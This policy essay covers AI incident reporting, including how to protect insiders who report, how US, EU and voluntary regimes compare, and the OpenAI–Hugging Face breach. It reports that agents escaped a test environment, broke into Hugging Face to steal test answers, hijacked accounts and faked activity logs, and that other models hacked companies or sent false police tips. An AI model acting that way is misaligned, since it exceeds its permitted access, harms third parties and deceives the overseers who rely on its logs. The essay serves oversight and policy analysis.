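The technical version is the first, in order of increasing detail, in which the contractor can be identified. A 24-hour window that covers every shift leaves all eight suspects possible, whereas an exact time or the configuration error would narrow the list.

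The receiving body can reduce the danger by writing more than one technical version. Only the outside company needs the account name and the 24-hour window, to check them against its login records, so versions for other developers can omit both. The body could also delay the accused developer's version until the outside company has found its own evidence.

Readers may still combine versions that carry the same reference number. For example, a researcher who also works with an affected company can match the coded record to the technical version. The body should therefore give each version its own number and use it on every copy of that version.

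Each additional reader also increases the chance of a leak. Suppose 40 companies each let five people read the technical versions, and each of these 200 readers independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A body that shares a report this widely should write it assuming that the accused developer will eventually read it.

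The user in case B, whose chatbot worsened a mental health crisis, could decide separately about each version. They might let investigators read the whole chat log and researchers count the case, but not let the provider see the exact wording. The provider would then have a harder time finding the fault.

### Minimum group sizes and delayed release

A body that publishes statistics can withhold any category with fewer than a set number of reports, such as five. That rule can fail if the body also publishes a total. Suppose a quarterly table shows 20 reports, with 12 about privacy, seven about fraud and a blank for unauthorised access. Anybody can subtract 19 from 20 and find that the blank stands for one report. The body could prevent this by merging unauthorised access with fraud or by hiding a second category.

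It should also set a minimum number of developers. Five reports about a single developer may all describe the same night, so publishing them as a group would hide little. Even a category with 50 reports from ten companies would not enlarge the group of eight people who could have seen the logs in case A.

Delaying publication makes it harder for a developer to connect a report with something an employee did. But if a regulator publishes every report exactly 90 days after receiving it, the developer can count back 90 days and check who was opening logs at the time. If the regulator releases each quarter's reports together at the end of the following quarter, the developer has about 13 weeks of possible dates to search.

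Each version could follow its own timetable. The outside company in case A should get its warning within days, because the agent's user account might still be open. Other developers could receive the technical lesson a few weeks later, and the public summary could wait for the next quarterly release. Software security researchers already stagger disclosure by giving a manufacturer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a fault before they publish it.

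Companies also benefit from delay, sometimes for worse reasons. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

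### How existing arrangements share reports

Public databases show all readers the same entry, usually based on published news. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined had reporting systems beyond independent databases like these. They also think AI databases need support from industry and government to contribute much to safety.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, uses a restricted system instead. It launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 with participants including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon. An organisation submits an incident through a website, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with a closed group of members. Organisations that contribute incidents can be considered for membership, which gives them a reason to take part. The contractor in case A would first need to know who the members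 are, because the accused developer might be one of them.

Some frontier developers have a separate agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories but says the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Such an agreement could help warn other large developers quickly, but the warning may not reach a hospital or a small company whose system an agent has entered.

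Companies face stricter deadlines when they report to governments. The European deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, and those for New York's RAISE Act from Fischer and Presta. The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and uses essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53.

| Arrangement | Deadline | Who reads the report | Does public-records law reach it? | What the public gets |
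|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | None | Anyone, after editors review it | It makes no difference, since entries are public | The full entry |
| MITRE | None | MITRE, then members in anonymised form | Not directly, because MITRE is private | No public list of the shared incidents |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 |
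| RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new state office | New York can withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive material | An annual report by the office |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | 15 days, 10 after a death, or two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | It depends on national law, and the act protects confidential business information | No routine release of individual reports |

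These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't address slow detection. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it came before any reporting deadline would have started.

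The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the state's emergency office to provide a reporting channel that both developers and members of the public can use for critical safety incidents. The state could therefore compare a company's account with other people's. But the yearly publication may be hard to anonymise, because the law covers few developers. If only two companies could have reported an incident, each would know whether the other did.

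Some reports may not reach California. The statute's text on Counsel Stack lets the emergency office recognise a federal reporting rule as equivalent if it is at least as strict, even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to the state. A developer could then comply by reporting only to the federal government.

Article 73 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 55 of the same act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to that office, which judged the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

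### The US federal process

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. In October 2026, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website, the task force described reporting as a national security obligation. But Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement specified no penalties. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* adds that the task force is not a regulator and that the companies' September accord with the White House sets no reporting deadline.

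On 16 October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Case A would count as a control incident even if the agent did no damage, provided nobody had told it to enter the outside company's system.

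The agencies want companies to share incidents and near misses with a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, and with the National Security Agency. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should also disclose details to the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Federal public-records law applies to what the agencies hold, with exemptions for trade secrets and classified material.

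The centre at NIST is not in a strong position to handle these reports. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research and whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An employee might hesitate to trust it with a name, and companies might wonder whether anyone there would pass on the lessons from their reports.

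The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after 4 October. It is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed progress towards national reporting standards.

The task force has also encouraged agencies to relax enforcement, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, describes a 12-month measure to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Helping the victim of an attack is easier to justify than excusing the company whose agent carried it out.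 Neither version would protect an employee who reported the incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, the victim, made the breach public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. According to KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. The National (2026) reported that Hugging Face also told law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

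Shah's *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive then asked OpenAI to share its complete records with independent researchers. On 27 July, Hugging Face published its own timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes as giving times to the minute and quoting commands word for word. Hugging Face could publish this much detail because its own security team had discovered the intrusion, so it had no confidential source to protect.

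The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the findings of OpenAI's investigation, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report and the nonprofits published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

The nonprofits used a form of tiered access. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and saw material that the public did not. In their report, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers could not inspect the missing material, but they did not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone that it did not change the findings.

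However, the investigators could not answer some of the most important questions. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had investigated the incident. They concentrated mostly on 7 to 13 July, and according to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days in total, starting on 26 June. Yet an internal OpenAI team had noticed by late May that models were reaching the internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Three weeks after the two reports came out, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May.

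California's emergency office received no mandatory report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, one of its officials said the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had not intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena's analysis shows why officials could reach that conclusion. The breach caused no injury, death or catastrophic damage, so only the law's fourth kind of incident could apply: a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had published evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. Lawyers could still dispute whether the breach showed a materially greater risk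 of catastrophe.

Officials may need an investigation to decide whether the law required a report, but without a report they may not know there is anything to investigate. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a short notice of unexpected or serious security failures, followed by a fuller report once the company has the incident under control.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, suggests how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If that is right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegation, and the total is not a count of successful attacks.

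### Near misses, investigations and safe harbour

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes several changes based on such cases. Companies would have to report near misses and incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. Sufficiently serious events, including near misses, would require independent investigations. Companies would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what had failed, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

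If these rules applied to case A, the developer would have to report the intrusion even if the agent had only looked around. That could also protect the contractor, because when companies routinely report such events, an official who asks about the intrusion doesn't necessarily reveal that an employee has talked. A developer that broke the rule by staying silent would still suspect one of the eight, but it would also have more to lose if retaliation drew attention to the case.

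GovAI also wants governments to pilot a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. It is hard to decide how much to excuse. Promising not to use the report itself against the company might encourage honesty, but complete immunity for the event would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so a company would gain little from a misleading account. The protection could also end if the company punished an employee who had supplied the facts.

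An independent investigator would need legal powers that METR and Redwood Research did not have. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Such an agency could read the full file and decide for itself what to ask, including what the company knew in the weeks before the incident.

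### Reporting beyond frontier models

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects that these rules cover too few systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act identifies risky models largely by the computing power and money spent on training, so it can miss a smaller model that runs as an agent with access to a bank account or a company network. They would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

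Matias and Zhang also point to a 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. The original developer of a downloadable model usually cannot see what it does on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and run agents.

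A wider system would collect evidence that frontier developers don't have, but reporters at small organisations, such as a clinic with three employees, would be harder to hide. Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, standards for analysing incidents, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. The body receiving a report would also need to prepare the different versions of it for a small organisation, which probably has no one who could do this safely.

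### Whom confidentiality protects

Critics of confidential company reports can argue that secrecy protects companies more than reporters. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests even when no employee took a risk to supply the information. Customers may never learn from the anonymised yearly publication which developer had the problem. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups complained in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

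In case A, hiding the developer's name from the public does little to protect the contractor, because the developer already knows whom to suspect. The receiving body protects the contractor much better by withholding the identifying details and any sign that an insider supplied the information. It can do this without hiding the developer's name or the fact that managers had received a warning.

Companies have some legitimate secrets. If a developer has not yet repaired the weakness that let its agent escape, naming the developer and describing the weakness could invite an attack. That reason for secrecy ends once the repair is complete. A law could therefore set an expiry date for the company's confidentiality, perhaps six months after the report, but keep the reporter's details confidential indefinitely. Officials would have to explain any extension of the company's confidentiality.

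It would be harder to name a very small company without exposing the reporter. If a start-up with only four engineers were named, journalists, customers and future employers would know whom to suspect, even if the start-up itself had already guessed. The receiving body could ask the reporter before releasing the name, but the company would benefit if the reporter was too afraid to agree, and it might pressure all four engineers to refuse.
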